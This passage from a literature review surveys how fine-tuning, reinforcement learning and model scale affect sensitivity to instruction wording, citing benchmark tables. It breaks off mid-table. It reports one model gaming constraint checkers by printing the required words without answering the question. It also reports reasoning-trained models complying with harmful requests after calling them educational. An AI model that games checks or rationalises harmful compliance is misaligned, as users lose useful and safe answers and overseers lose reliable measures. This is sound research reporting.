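Average scores hide much of the sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model answers one of two questions correctly only with template A and the other only with template B. Both templates score 50%, even though the wording determines whether each answer is correct. Sadrieh estimates that 54% of the variation on individual examples is of this kind and is missed when only the templates' average scores are compared.

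To capture it, Sadrieh computes the variance of the score across templates for each example:

$$v = \frac{(s_1 - m)^2 + (s_2 - m)^2 + \dots + (s_k - m)^2}{k}$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the example's scores with the $k$ templates, and $m$ is their average. $v$ is 0.25 if the model is right with half of the templates and wrong with the rest, and zero if the score never changes. The final measure leaves out examples that the model gets wrong with every template.

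Training on several templates cut this variance by between a third and three quarters on known tasks, where the models had practised the templates. On new tasks, where they had not, it cut the variance by only 9% to 14% in three models and slightly raised it in Qwen3-8B. The gap between the best and worst template there also stayed large, at 20 to 31 points.

Sadrieh traces part of the problem to the training step. Each template gives a gradient, which specifies how far and in which direction to move every weight. For 57% of the weights in Llama3.2-1B, at least two templates gave opposite directions, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. To deal with this, a method called Prompt-TIES first discards the smallest 20% of values in each gradient. Then, for each weight, it finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the values in that direction.

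Compared with ordinary training on several templates, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance on new tasks by 41% in the smaller Llama and 55% in the smaller Qwen. It did much less for the 8B models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. Even for the small models, the reductions were only 8% and 2% when the models just had to rank the permitted answers. A more consistent model can still be wrong. On one question about the likely result of a couple's engagement, the model trained with Prompt-TIES chose the wrong answer, "They took some time apart", with all seven templates.

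### Tuning on a single instruction

Much fine-tuning uses one task and one fixed instruction. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured how this affects a model's dependence on the instruction's wording. Choi fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on 10,000 examples to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using the labels "Relevant" and "Irrelevant".

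For the test, each model ranked 100 passages per query under ten paraphrased instructions, none of which matched a training instruction exactly. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. If $M(\theta, I_k)$ is the score of model $\theta$ with instruction $I_k$, the sensitivity and its change after tuning on instruction $T$ are

$$S(\theta) = \operatorname{Std}_{k}\, M(\theta, I_k), \qquad \Delta S_T = S_{\text{post}}^{T} - S_{\text{pre}}$$

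Choi compared a short training instruction, $T_A$, with a long one, $T_B$, that defines relevance in detail. These are the values of $S$, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on the short instruction | Tuned on the long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
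| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

Tuning on one instruction made the two smaller Qwen models 54% to 71% less sensitive, and both also ranked passages better. Qwen3-8B was less sensitive to begin with, and its change in sensitivity is not distinguishable from zero under either training instruction, $T_A$ or $T_B$. But the difference between the two changes, $D = \Delta S_{T_B} - \Delta S_{T_A}$, is 0.0103 (95% confidence interval 0.0021 to 0.0173). A third training instruction, which like $T_B$ is longer than $T_A$, gave almost the same difference. Gemma showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be chance, and Mistral showed none.

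The scores for individual instructions suggest that the difference in Qwen3-8B comes from the first test instruction, which is only a brief question, "Does the passage answer the query?", followed by the two labels. Tuning on the long instruction lowered the model's score with this question from 0.702 to 0.690, while its average over all ten instructions rose. Without this question, $S$ is about 0.013 both before and after tuning. Tuning on the short instruction raised the score with the question to 0.727. These results are consistent with long training instructions making a model worse at short ones, but they come from one test instruction and one model. In Qwen3-1.7B, the score with this question more than doubled after either kind of tuning.

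The larger difficulty is that a low $S$ can also mean that a model ignores its instructions. All ten test instructions call for the same judgement with the same labels, so a model that ignored them and always judged relevance would score the same with each, and its sensitivity would be zero. The Sokoban models that kept using the old names for moves had learned to ignore instructions in this way. Testing whether Choi's models still use their instructions would require changing the task, for example by asking for the irrelevant passages.

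Choi also found that the scoring method can change the conclusion. On a second task, about products in an online shop, tuning appeared to raise Qwen3-8B's sensitivity from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171 when Choi scored the model's written answers. The increase mostly disappeared when Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, although more than 99% of the written answers were valid labels.

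But in this experiment the test instructions included the training instructions, and each model did unusually well on the one it was trained on. If we leave that instruction out, the first increase becomes a decrease, from about 0.012 to 0.008, and the second shrinks by about half. So some of the apparent sensitivity is only due to a good score on a familiar instruction.

### Losses that pull equivalent instructions together

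Instead of hoping that a model will learn to treat paraphrases alike, one can add this to the training loss. Sun and colleagues did so with a soft prompt and a penalty on differences between the model's answers. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, applied the same idea to a model's internal vectors. Their method, CoIN, adds the loss

$$L_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h,\,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\cos(h,\,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

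The vector $h$ represents an instruction together with its input and answer. The vector $h^+$ represents the same input and answer with a reworded instruction, and each $h_j^-$ represents the original instruction with a different input and answer. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is 0.05. With one $h^-$ and equal cosines, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If the cosine with $h$ is 0.9 for $h^+$ and 0.8 for $h^-$, the loss falls to about 0.13.

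Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca on 25 FLAN datasets, with and without this loss, and tested it on ten classification datasets. These are average accuracies with the original test instructions and with four kinds of change:

| Test instructions | Ordinary loss | With the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 71.1 |
| Damaged letters | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Replaced words | 63.1 | 67.5 |
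| Random characters added | 65.8 | 68.8 |
| Paraphrased | 67.9 | 69.4 |

The average gain is 2.9 points, slightly more than the 2.5 given in the paper's abstract. Although training used only paraphrases, scores improved least on paraphrased instructions and most on instructions with replaced words. This is modest evidence that training on one kind of change helps with others. However, all the tasks had appeared in training.

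The loss also doesn't reward a model for using its instructions. If a model ignored the instruction completely, $h$ and $h^+$ would be identical, which is what the loss trains for, and the model could still tell $h$ from $h^-$ by the input and answer. Yan and colleagues did try examples from other tasks as the contrast, but these helped little because the model could already tell them apart.

Sadrieh retested CoIN on new tasks, along with PPCL, a method that penalises differences between the model's output probabilities under different templates. Neither method had a higher average ROUGE-L than plain training on several templates for any of the four models. PPCL made the smaller Llama more consistent across the templates it was trained on, but not across new ones.

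CoIN brought the vectors of equivalent prompts together, but mainly at the last token of the answer, which doesn't exist yet when a person types a request. Sadrieh therefore moved the loss to the last token of the prompt and retrained the two small models. Equivalent prompts now had clearly similar vectors at that token, but the average score didn't improve for Llama and fell by 4.4 points for Qwen. Making the vectors similar is apparently not enough to improve performance on new instructions.

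### Many instructions for one input

*MUFFIN* instead changes the answer along with the instruction. Lou and colleagues had ChatGPT list aspects of each input and then write tasks based on them. They also had GPT-4 pick human-written instructions from SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS that suited the input.

Lou and colleagues also compared *MUFFIN* with human-written data. They trained models on 68,000 examples from either *MUFFIN* or SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS. The scores are ROUGE-L in the first column and exact match in the others:

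| Model and training data | SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS test | MMLU | T0's held-out tasks | Hard BIG-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion, human-written | 43.3 | 37.0 | 48.7 | 19.6 |
| T5, 3 billion, *MUFFIN* | 42.6 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 14.3 |
| T5, 11 billion, human-written | 47.8 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 29.8 |
| T5, 11 billion, *MUFFIN* | 48.3 | 41.8 | 57.7 | 20.5 |
| Llama2, 13 billion, human-written | 52.4 | 31.4 | 46.4 | 12.3 |
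| Llama2, 13 billion, *MUFFIN* | 49.7 | 37.7 | 56.0 | 19.0 |

Llama2 trained on *MUFFIN* did worse on the test that shares a format with the human-written data and better on the three tests in other formats, which may be evidence of better reading. But the smaller T5 did worse with *MUFFIN* on all four tests, and the larger T5 did worse on two. *MUFFIN* also contains many multiple-choice questions, which could help with MMLU and T0's tasks.

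Human-written data has advantages unrelated to how many instructions each input has. Two graduate students checked 200 examples from *MUFFIN* and found the instruction, input and answer all correct in only 72.5%. So the comparison can't show whether sharing inputs works. Testing that would require the same instructions, with answers of equal quality, arranged once with shared inputs and once without.

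### Seen and unseen changes in graph models

*Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest test of an unseen change, though in a different kind of model. It examines language models that take networks as input, such as scientific papers linked by citations. An encoder turns a paper and its neighbours into vectors, which take the place of words in the prompt, and the model then has to name the paper's category. Developers usually train and test such models with one fixed instruction.

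Zhang and colleagues changed this instruction in four ways. They rephrased it, replaced the category names with new ones, asked for the least likely category, or replaced the request with an irrelevant sentence, for example about ducks that want to hold a concert. They then retrained two models, LLaGA and GraphGPT, with rephrased instructions and new category names, keeping the amount of training data the same. The table shows scores before and after, averaged over three datasets per model:

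| Test instruction | In the new training? | LLaGA before | LLaGA after | GraphGPT before | GraphGPT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | 84.6 | 86.1 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| Rephrased | yes | 82.8 | 85.9 | 44.1 | 58.3 |
| New category names | yes | 15.7 | 89.8 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| Least likely category | no | 2.7 | 1.6 | 47.6 | 27.7 |
| Irrelevant sentence | no | 2.8 | 0.0 | 82.4 | 66.4 |

In the first three rows, the score is accuracy. In the fourth, it is how often a model stopped giving a category it had correctly named before, and in the last, how often it named no category at all. Nonsense would count as a success in these two rows, so a high score is weak evidence that the model read the instruction, while a low score is much stronger evidence that it didn't. After the extra training, LLaGA replied to every irrelevant sentence with a category.

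LLaGA also shows why insensitivity to wording can mislead. Before the extra training, rephrasing the prompt lowered its score by less than two points because the model named the most likely category almost regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

The pattern fits the argument about shortcuts. New category names change the expected answer, so the model had to use them, and LLaGA's score rose from 15.7 to 89.8. If the training used the same new names as the test, the model may only have learned a second set of labels. Every training instruction still asked for the most likely category, so the model could answer correctly without checking whether that was the request.

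These models differ from ordinary language models, and graph vectors may be unusually hard to combine with new instructions. When Zhang and colleagues described the papers in words to GPT-3.5, without extra training, it scored 89.6 on the least likely category and 97.5 on irrelevant sentences. This again suggests that narrow tuning can remove an ability a language model already has.

### Does variety teach reading or cover more cases?

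Most of the evidence here suggests that varied instructions help by covering more cases, rather than by teaching a model to read instructions in general. A general skill should extend to kinds of instruction that training left out, while the benefit of coverage should shrink as the test moves away from the training data. Sadrieh's gains shrank on new tasks, and the improvement in consistency nearly disappeared. The graph models improved on the changes they were trained on and mostly got worse on the others.

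The best evidence that models learn something more general comes from the string-rewriting experiments, in which models could apply new rules once they had trained on enough others. But unlike paraphrases, each rule changed the right answer, so whether instructions change the answer may matter more than how many there are.

Training a model on the formats people use may be enough for it to handle differences in format. The number of possible tasks is endless, but instructions come in far fewer formats, so a developer can include paragraphs, single sentences and keywords, with and without demonstrations, in the training data. For example, when Chandra and colleagues trained SALMONN on six kinds of caption, it kept most of its ability to follow terse instructions.

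None of these studies trained a model on several instruction formats and then tested it on the same tasks in a format left out of training. That experiment would show whether a model trained on instructions written as paragraphs and sentences can also follow ones written as keywords.

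## Do larger models and reinforcement learning remove the problem?

Larger models and reinforcement learning mostly remove the problem for everyday phrasing. If a request contains everything a model needs, the best models of 2025 and 2026 answer about equally well whether it is plain, elaborate or curt. They are less reliable when a request contains an unfamiliar kind of requirement, and an awkward prompt layout can still lower a strong model's score by many points. Narrow fine-tuning can also still leave a model, at least a small one, unable to work in any format except the one it was trained on.

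Most of the experiments on instruction format used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and few of those models were trained with reinforcement learning. So their scores are a poor guide to how current systems perform.

### Different prompts for the same question

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and most learn to do so through reinforcement learning. One prompt simply asked for the answer. Another cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and a third demanded the letter of the answer and nothing else. These are the accuracies of six of the models:

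| Model | Plain question | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku showed statistically that accuracy under any two of the prompts differed by no more than two points. Results for the two small models in the last rows varied too much to show the same, but their average accuracy also changed by no more than 1.5 points. Turning off reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had a larger effect than any change of prompt, lowering accuracy by up to 8 points.

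This is good evidence about ordinary differences in phrasing, but they are easy to handle in this test. A question followed by five options makes the task obvious, so a model could do well without reading the instruction. The large models also had almost no room to improve with a better prompt.

Harder or more specialised tasks still produce large differences. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to decide whether a contract clause contained a promise not to sue. It got 83 of 154 cases right when the prompt included a rule and solved examples. It got 143 right when the prompt contained only the rule, the clause and a request to answer yes or no. Removing the solved examples therefore raised its score by 39 percentage points, whereas such examples usually helped most of the older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored above 87% on this task and on four others where GPT-5.4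 did badly. GPT-5.4's improvement on the contract task doesn't prove that the prompt caused its low scores on the other four.

The best format can also differ between models. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) had models calculate the state of an electrical grid. One change in prompt format raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error from 0.257 to 0.445 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.772 to 0.672. GPT-3.5 Turbo was far off in at least 90% of cases with every format. The researchers suggest that format matters most when a model can do a task but hasn't mastered it. Three models are too few to establish this, but it would also explain why GPT-5's LSAT scores barely changed.

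### Ten versions of the same request

Average accuracy can hide failures on particular versions of a request. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built ten related versions of each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, an instruction-following test. They gave a model credit only if it passed all ten. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts. Under the stricter rule its score was 18.3% lower, at about 78%, still the best of 46 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell by 54.7%, so newer models have improved a great deal.

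GPT-5's drop to 78% doesn't show that the new versions were any harder for it than the originals. If a model passes each prompt 97.6% of the time and its failures are random, it will pass all ten only 78% of the time.

Some versions also change more than the wording. For a prompt that asks for a blog post of at least 400 words, one version rephrases the request, another adds a rule about blank lines between paragraphs, and a third changes the task slightly by asking for around 450 words instead. In a preliminary test with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues varied only the requested length and found that a change as small as "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many answers fail. Misreading is an unlikely explanation. Models are imprecise at counting words, and some of the variation may just be the difference between two runs.

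Still, consistency is partly separate from accuracy. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ranked 17th on the original prompts and 7th under the stricter rule.

### New output constraints

IFEval checks whether an answer obeys constraints such as a minimum length, but it has only 25 types of constraint. Developers know these types, and some generate training data from the same list, so a high score may reflect practice. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test that adds 58 new types of constraint to 300 previously unreleased requests from real users. The new constraints include keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions and writing every third word in French. These instructions fully specify what counts as a correct answer.

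Models with as few as two billion parameters score above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading models of early 2025, score below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the familiar constraints.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the new constraints are also harder. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included challenging ones, and most people would find it easier to write 400 words than to put every third word in French. The gap between the two tests therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty.

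Newer models do much better. In Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent ranking, Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Even the leader fails about one time in six. The improvement is hard to interpret because the 58 constraints have been public since July 2025, and some developers may have trained on similar ones. If they did, IFBench no longer tests how their models handle unfamiliar requirements.

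### Training with automatic checks

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models to follow constraints, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a short program checks each answer against each constraint. For $n$ constraints, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the result of the check on constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight.

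The training algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage is

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers meet the only constraint and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the four good answers have an advantage of 1.73 each and the others −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The method can only strengthen something that the model already does occasionally.

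Ignoring the instruction is costly here, because the same request may come with a limit of 3 sentences in one prompt and 20 in another. Pyatkin and colleagues used the 25 constraints from IFEval and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. These are the results for TÜLU-3-8B, an open model that had already been through supervised and preference training:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
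| IFEval (constraints used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, constraints on words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, constraints on sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| IFBench, constraints on format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench, constraints on counts | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

The 19.1-point gain on IFBench shows that training on some constraints helps with others. (The paper's introduction gives a final score of 45.9, but its tables give 44.6.) The model still fails most of the new constraints, though it meets more than nine in ten of those it was trained on.

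A comparison with direct preference optimisation (DPO) suggests that reinforcement learning helps most with the kinds of instruction used in training. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts, constraints and checking programs for both methods, and started from the same two versions of TÜLU. The models trained with GRPO scored 9 to 10 points higher than those trained with DPO on IFEval, but only 1.3 to 3.4 points higher on IFBench.

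Models can do worse even when only the number in a familiar constraint changes. For example, models trained on maximum lengths of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on maximums of 1 to 20 did consistently worse than when both used the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on exactly those values, and often better. Here too, variety helps by covering what the test requires.

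Reasoning may help with transfer. Pyatkin and colleagues applied the same training to base models, which had no earlier instruction tuning, and prompted them to reason before answering. On IFBench, the model trained from base Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7, while the one trained from the instruction-tuned version scored 45.9. Starting from the base model also gave higher scores in two other model families, by 2.0 and 9.5 points. But the model trained from base Qwen scored only 15.3 on school mathematics problems and 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, so it was good at following constraints but not useful as an assistant.

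TÜLU's lower score on AlpacaEval 2 has a similar cause. One prompt was a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and the answer had to include certain words, run to at least 972 words and have six highlighted sections. The trained model repeatedly printed the required words in bold and never mentioned the price. The checks couldn't detect this because they test only the constraints.

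To discourage such answers, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that rates general quality. An answer that met the constraints gained an extra point for a high rating and lost half a point for a low one. This restored the AlpacaEval 2 score to 31.6, but IFBench fell to 30, leaving less than a quarter of the original gain. They describe the model as "slightly lower" on instruction following. That is fair for IFEval, where it scored 86.1, but not for the new constraints. The run was fairly short, at 1,100 steps, so longer training might have recovered more of the gain.

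All of this evidence comes from prompts that put new requirements in a familiar layout. In the standard version of IFBench, each prompt is a request followed by one or two constraints in plain sentences, as in IFEval.

### New content and new format in tool use

Tool use allows a cleaner test of format, because a model must write each tool call in a fixed syntax that a program can run. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 300 tasks from one tool-use benchmark and tested it on ACEBench, which has different tools. They ran the ACEBench test once with calls in Qwen's own format, as in training, so that only the content was new, and once with ACEBench's template, so that the format was new too.

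| Training | Benchmark used in training | New content | New content and format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Supervised | 16.8 | 24.1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 17.3 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning alternating with corrections | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| The same, with written reflections on mistakes | 25.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

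The last two columns cover the same tasks, so this comparison is much better controlled than Gu and colleagues' experiment with short prompts. The new format lowered the original model's score by 5.6 points. After supervised training, the model's score fell from 24.1 to zero when it had to use the new format. So the model could use the new format until training on another one removed that ability, much as Lin and colleagues' models lost the ability to use new names for the moves in Sokoban.

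After reinforcement learning, the model failed completely in the format it had practised but performed almost normally in ACEBench's. Hao and colleagues traced the failure to the special markers that open a tool call and end a turn. Training made these markers increasingly likely, until the model opened a call and immediately ended its turn without writing anything. ACEBench's template apparently doesn't trigger this behaviour, so the model could still use its older skills there.

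Reinforcement learning taught the model nothing useful for the new format, where its score of 24.8 is slightly below the 26.0 it had before any training, and it made the model worse elsewhere. None of the methods in the table beat the original model in either of the last two columns. The two that alternate reinforcement learning with supervised corrections did best on the training benchmark, but they too lost more than half of the original score when the format changed.

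These results come from one very small model and 300 training tasks. Hao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B but did not publish this comparison for it. A model hundreds of times larger, trained on many call formats, would probably not collapse in this way. But companies often fine-tune small models for a single set of tools, and those models could collapse in the same way.

### Longer training, better data and stronger base models

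Chu and colleagues' finding that models memorise under supervised training but generalise under reinforcement learning may depend on how the supervised training is done. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning traces. Other comparisons stopped training early or used weak models. Ren, Wang and colleagues therefore varied each of these conditions, training base models on mathematics and testing them on other tasks, including IFEval.

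The main dataset has 20,480 problems with long traces written by Qwen3-32B, and includes only traces that led to the right answer. During training, scores on several unrelated tests first fell and then recovered, usually to above their starting point. Answers grew very long during the dip and became shorter again as scores rose. If training had stopped during the dip, it would have appeared harmful.

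Repeated passes over a small set of examples worked better than one pass over a larger set. Qwen3-14B scored 64.2 on IFEval before training. With the number and size of training steps held constant, it scored 63.4 after eight passes over about 2,500 examples and 59.8 after one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over the full set, with larger batches, raised the score to 68.9. All the examples were mathematics problems, so the additional ones added little variety, and the result is consistent with the evidence that breadth matters more than repetition.

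Data quality and the base model made a bigger difference. These are scores on IFEval after training on four datasets:

| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 54.8 | 51.1 |
| Mathematics with long traces | 68.9 | 56.6 | 46.9 |
| The same, final solutions only | 71.7 | 63.7 | 52.6 |
| NuminaMath, with weaker solutions | 52.8 | 37.8 | 39.1 |
| Arithmetic game with long traces | 61.3 | 52.3 | 39.6 |

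Training on NuminaMath lowered instruction-following scores by 11 to 17 points in all three models, though it covers the same subject as the first dataset. Poor solutions in the training data can evidently harm instruction following more than a narrow subject does.

The long traces greatly improved reasoning in other fields, raising Qwen3-14B's score on GPQA, a hard science test, from 44.1 to 63.3. Final solutions alone raised it only to 48.3. But every model followed instructions better after training on final solutions alone. Ren and colleagues write that IFEval scores recover and end above the base model's, but InternLM's ended 4.2 points below. At least in supervised training, learning to reason is apparently different from learning to follow instructions.

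The rise with final solutions may also have a simple explanation. These were base models without instruction tuning, so imitating a capable assistant's solutions may mainly have taught them to answer in an orderly way, as Hewitt and colleagues' models learned to do from responses alone.

Ren and colleagues show convincingly that supervised training can carry over to new subjects. Their experiments are less informative about the failure Chu and colleagues found, because none of them changes a rule the model had practised. Lin and colleagues' results with fixed names show that longer training alone does not fix that failure.

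Training on long traces also made models comply more often with harmful requests, sometimes after writing in the trace that the purpose was educational. Training without traces increased this compliance much less.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

The best evidence on the consistency of the newest models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which uses 544 easy questions in families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each.

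The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed an average of 85.8% of families. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly and passed 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

If Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would get sixteen answers right in a row only about 70% of the time. It passed 92.4% of families, so its errors must be concentrated in a few of them. It answers most of these questions reliably across all four variants.

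The gap between single tries and whole families reflects more than sensitivity to wording. A variant can contain different objects or a different picture, which makes it a new question with a new answer, and a model can also fail by giving two different answers to the same prompt. Most of the errors also have little to do with language. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the prompts include an image, and that the most common mistakes were misjudging positions or directions and miscounting objects. If the 73% also held for Astra, other mistakes, including errors in logic and arithmetic, would affect only about 0.6% of its answers.

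Models also fail less often in ordinary use than on these questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had got it wrong in four attempts. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, which is lower than the score of any of the five best models.

The exam category closest to instruction following is text-only and has 13 families. It tests strict rules about format, or about what to leave out, that conflict with how a model would naturally answer. These rules are useful for finding remaining failures because a model can't satisfy them by answering as it usually does. A separate score for this category, with wording and content varied one at a time, would be a much better measure of how models handle unfamiliar instructions than the overall score.

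## What do current models do with a short request that leaves things out?

When a short request leaves something out, models tend to guess what the person wants instead of asking. The guess is often right, but it can change when other parts of the prompt change or when the developer updates the model. A model can understand every word of a request and still guess wrong. For example, "Summarise" is easy to understand but leaves open the length, the audience and the focus, whereas the new constraints in IFBench are fully specified but hard to meet.

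### When is guessing better than asking?

One can treat a request as a probability distribution over tasks. Let $p(t \mid I, x)$ be the share of people who want task $t$ among those who send instruction $I$ with input $x$. Let $\ell(a, t)$ be the cost of giving answer $a$ to someone who wants $t$. The best single guess then has an expected cost of

$$G = \min_a \sum_t p(t \mid I, x)\, \ell(a, t)$$

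Suppose a question costs $c$ and the reply settles which task the person wants. If a right answer then costs nothing, asking is better whenever $G > c$. If every wrong guess costs the same amount $L$, and $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the likeliest task, this becomes

$$p_{\max} < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

Take the request "Grammar:" followed by a faulty sentence. Suppose 80% of people want a correction, 15% an explanation and 5% a verdict. A wrong answer wastes 30 seconds, and a question takes 10 seconds to read and answer. Guessing "correction" costs 6 seconds on average, so it beats asking, even though one person in five gets the wrong thing. The other rows change the numbers:

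| Request | Likeliest task | Wrong guess costs | Question costs | Guessing costs on average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grammar:", clear favourite | 80% | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 6 seconds | guess |
| "Grammar:", weaker favourite | 60% | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 12 seconds | ask |
| An hour of programming | 95% | 60 minutes | 1 minute | 3 minutes | ask |

A model can also cover several tasks in one response. A corrected sentence with a one-line explanation would satisfy all three groups, and if the extra line takes three seconds to read, this is better than guessing which task the user meant or asking them.

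*LHAW* (2026), a test that removes information from long tasks, recommends asking only when the missing information is worth more than the interruption, but it does not quantify the burden of interrupting someone. To follow this rule, a model has to estimate both, which is difficult. A model that is too confident in its preferred interpretation will guess when it should ask.

### How often do models guess unstated requirements?

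Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. The requirements came from published prompts and GPT-4o's suggestions, and at least one of three annotators had to consider each one important.

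Each prompt stated only 10 of the 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement was stated equally often. A program or a language model checked every output against all 20. The language model agreed with human checkers 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which Yang and colleagues count as guessing it. That share was 70.7% for format requirements and only 22.9% for those that apply only under certain conditions. For the reasoning model o3-mini, it was 44.7%, slightly above the average.

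"Guessing" may overstate what a model does, because a model that opens every answer with a summary will meet a requirement for one without having inferred anything about the person. Such defaults presumably come from training on what most users like, so they work for common wishes and fail for unusual ones. The 98% threshold can also understate what a model does, because a model that warned about the weather nine times out of ten would not count as having guessed that requirement.

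Models' defaults also vary from prompt to prompt. Yang and colleagues found that when a requirement was unstated, the rate at which a model met it had a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Some of this variation came from conflicts between requirements. When they controlled for conflicts, the standard deviation was 7.9% for unstated requirements, almost ten times the 0.8% for stated ones.

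Model updates had a similar effect. Between successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write answers that are easy to skim.

Stating every requirement is also only a partial fix, because performance on the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as their number rose from 1 to 19. Yang and colleagues got better results by searching for the requirements worth stating and omitting those the model already met, which also shortened the prompts by 43%. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle long lists better. The prompts also gave the task and ten requirements, so they were far more complete than a three-word request.

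### The same instruction in pieces

People often supply missing details later in the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use these later details. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task and split each into pieces. In one instruction, a school maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. The first piece asks only how long before he is ready for the snowball fight.

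GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so a model could try several times. As a control, Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list. They ran each condition ten times per instruction with 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations. These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro:

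| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces at once | One piece at a time |
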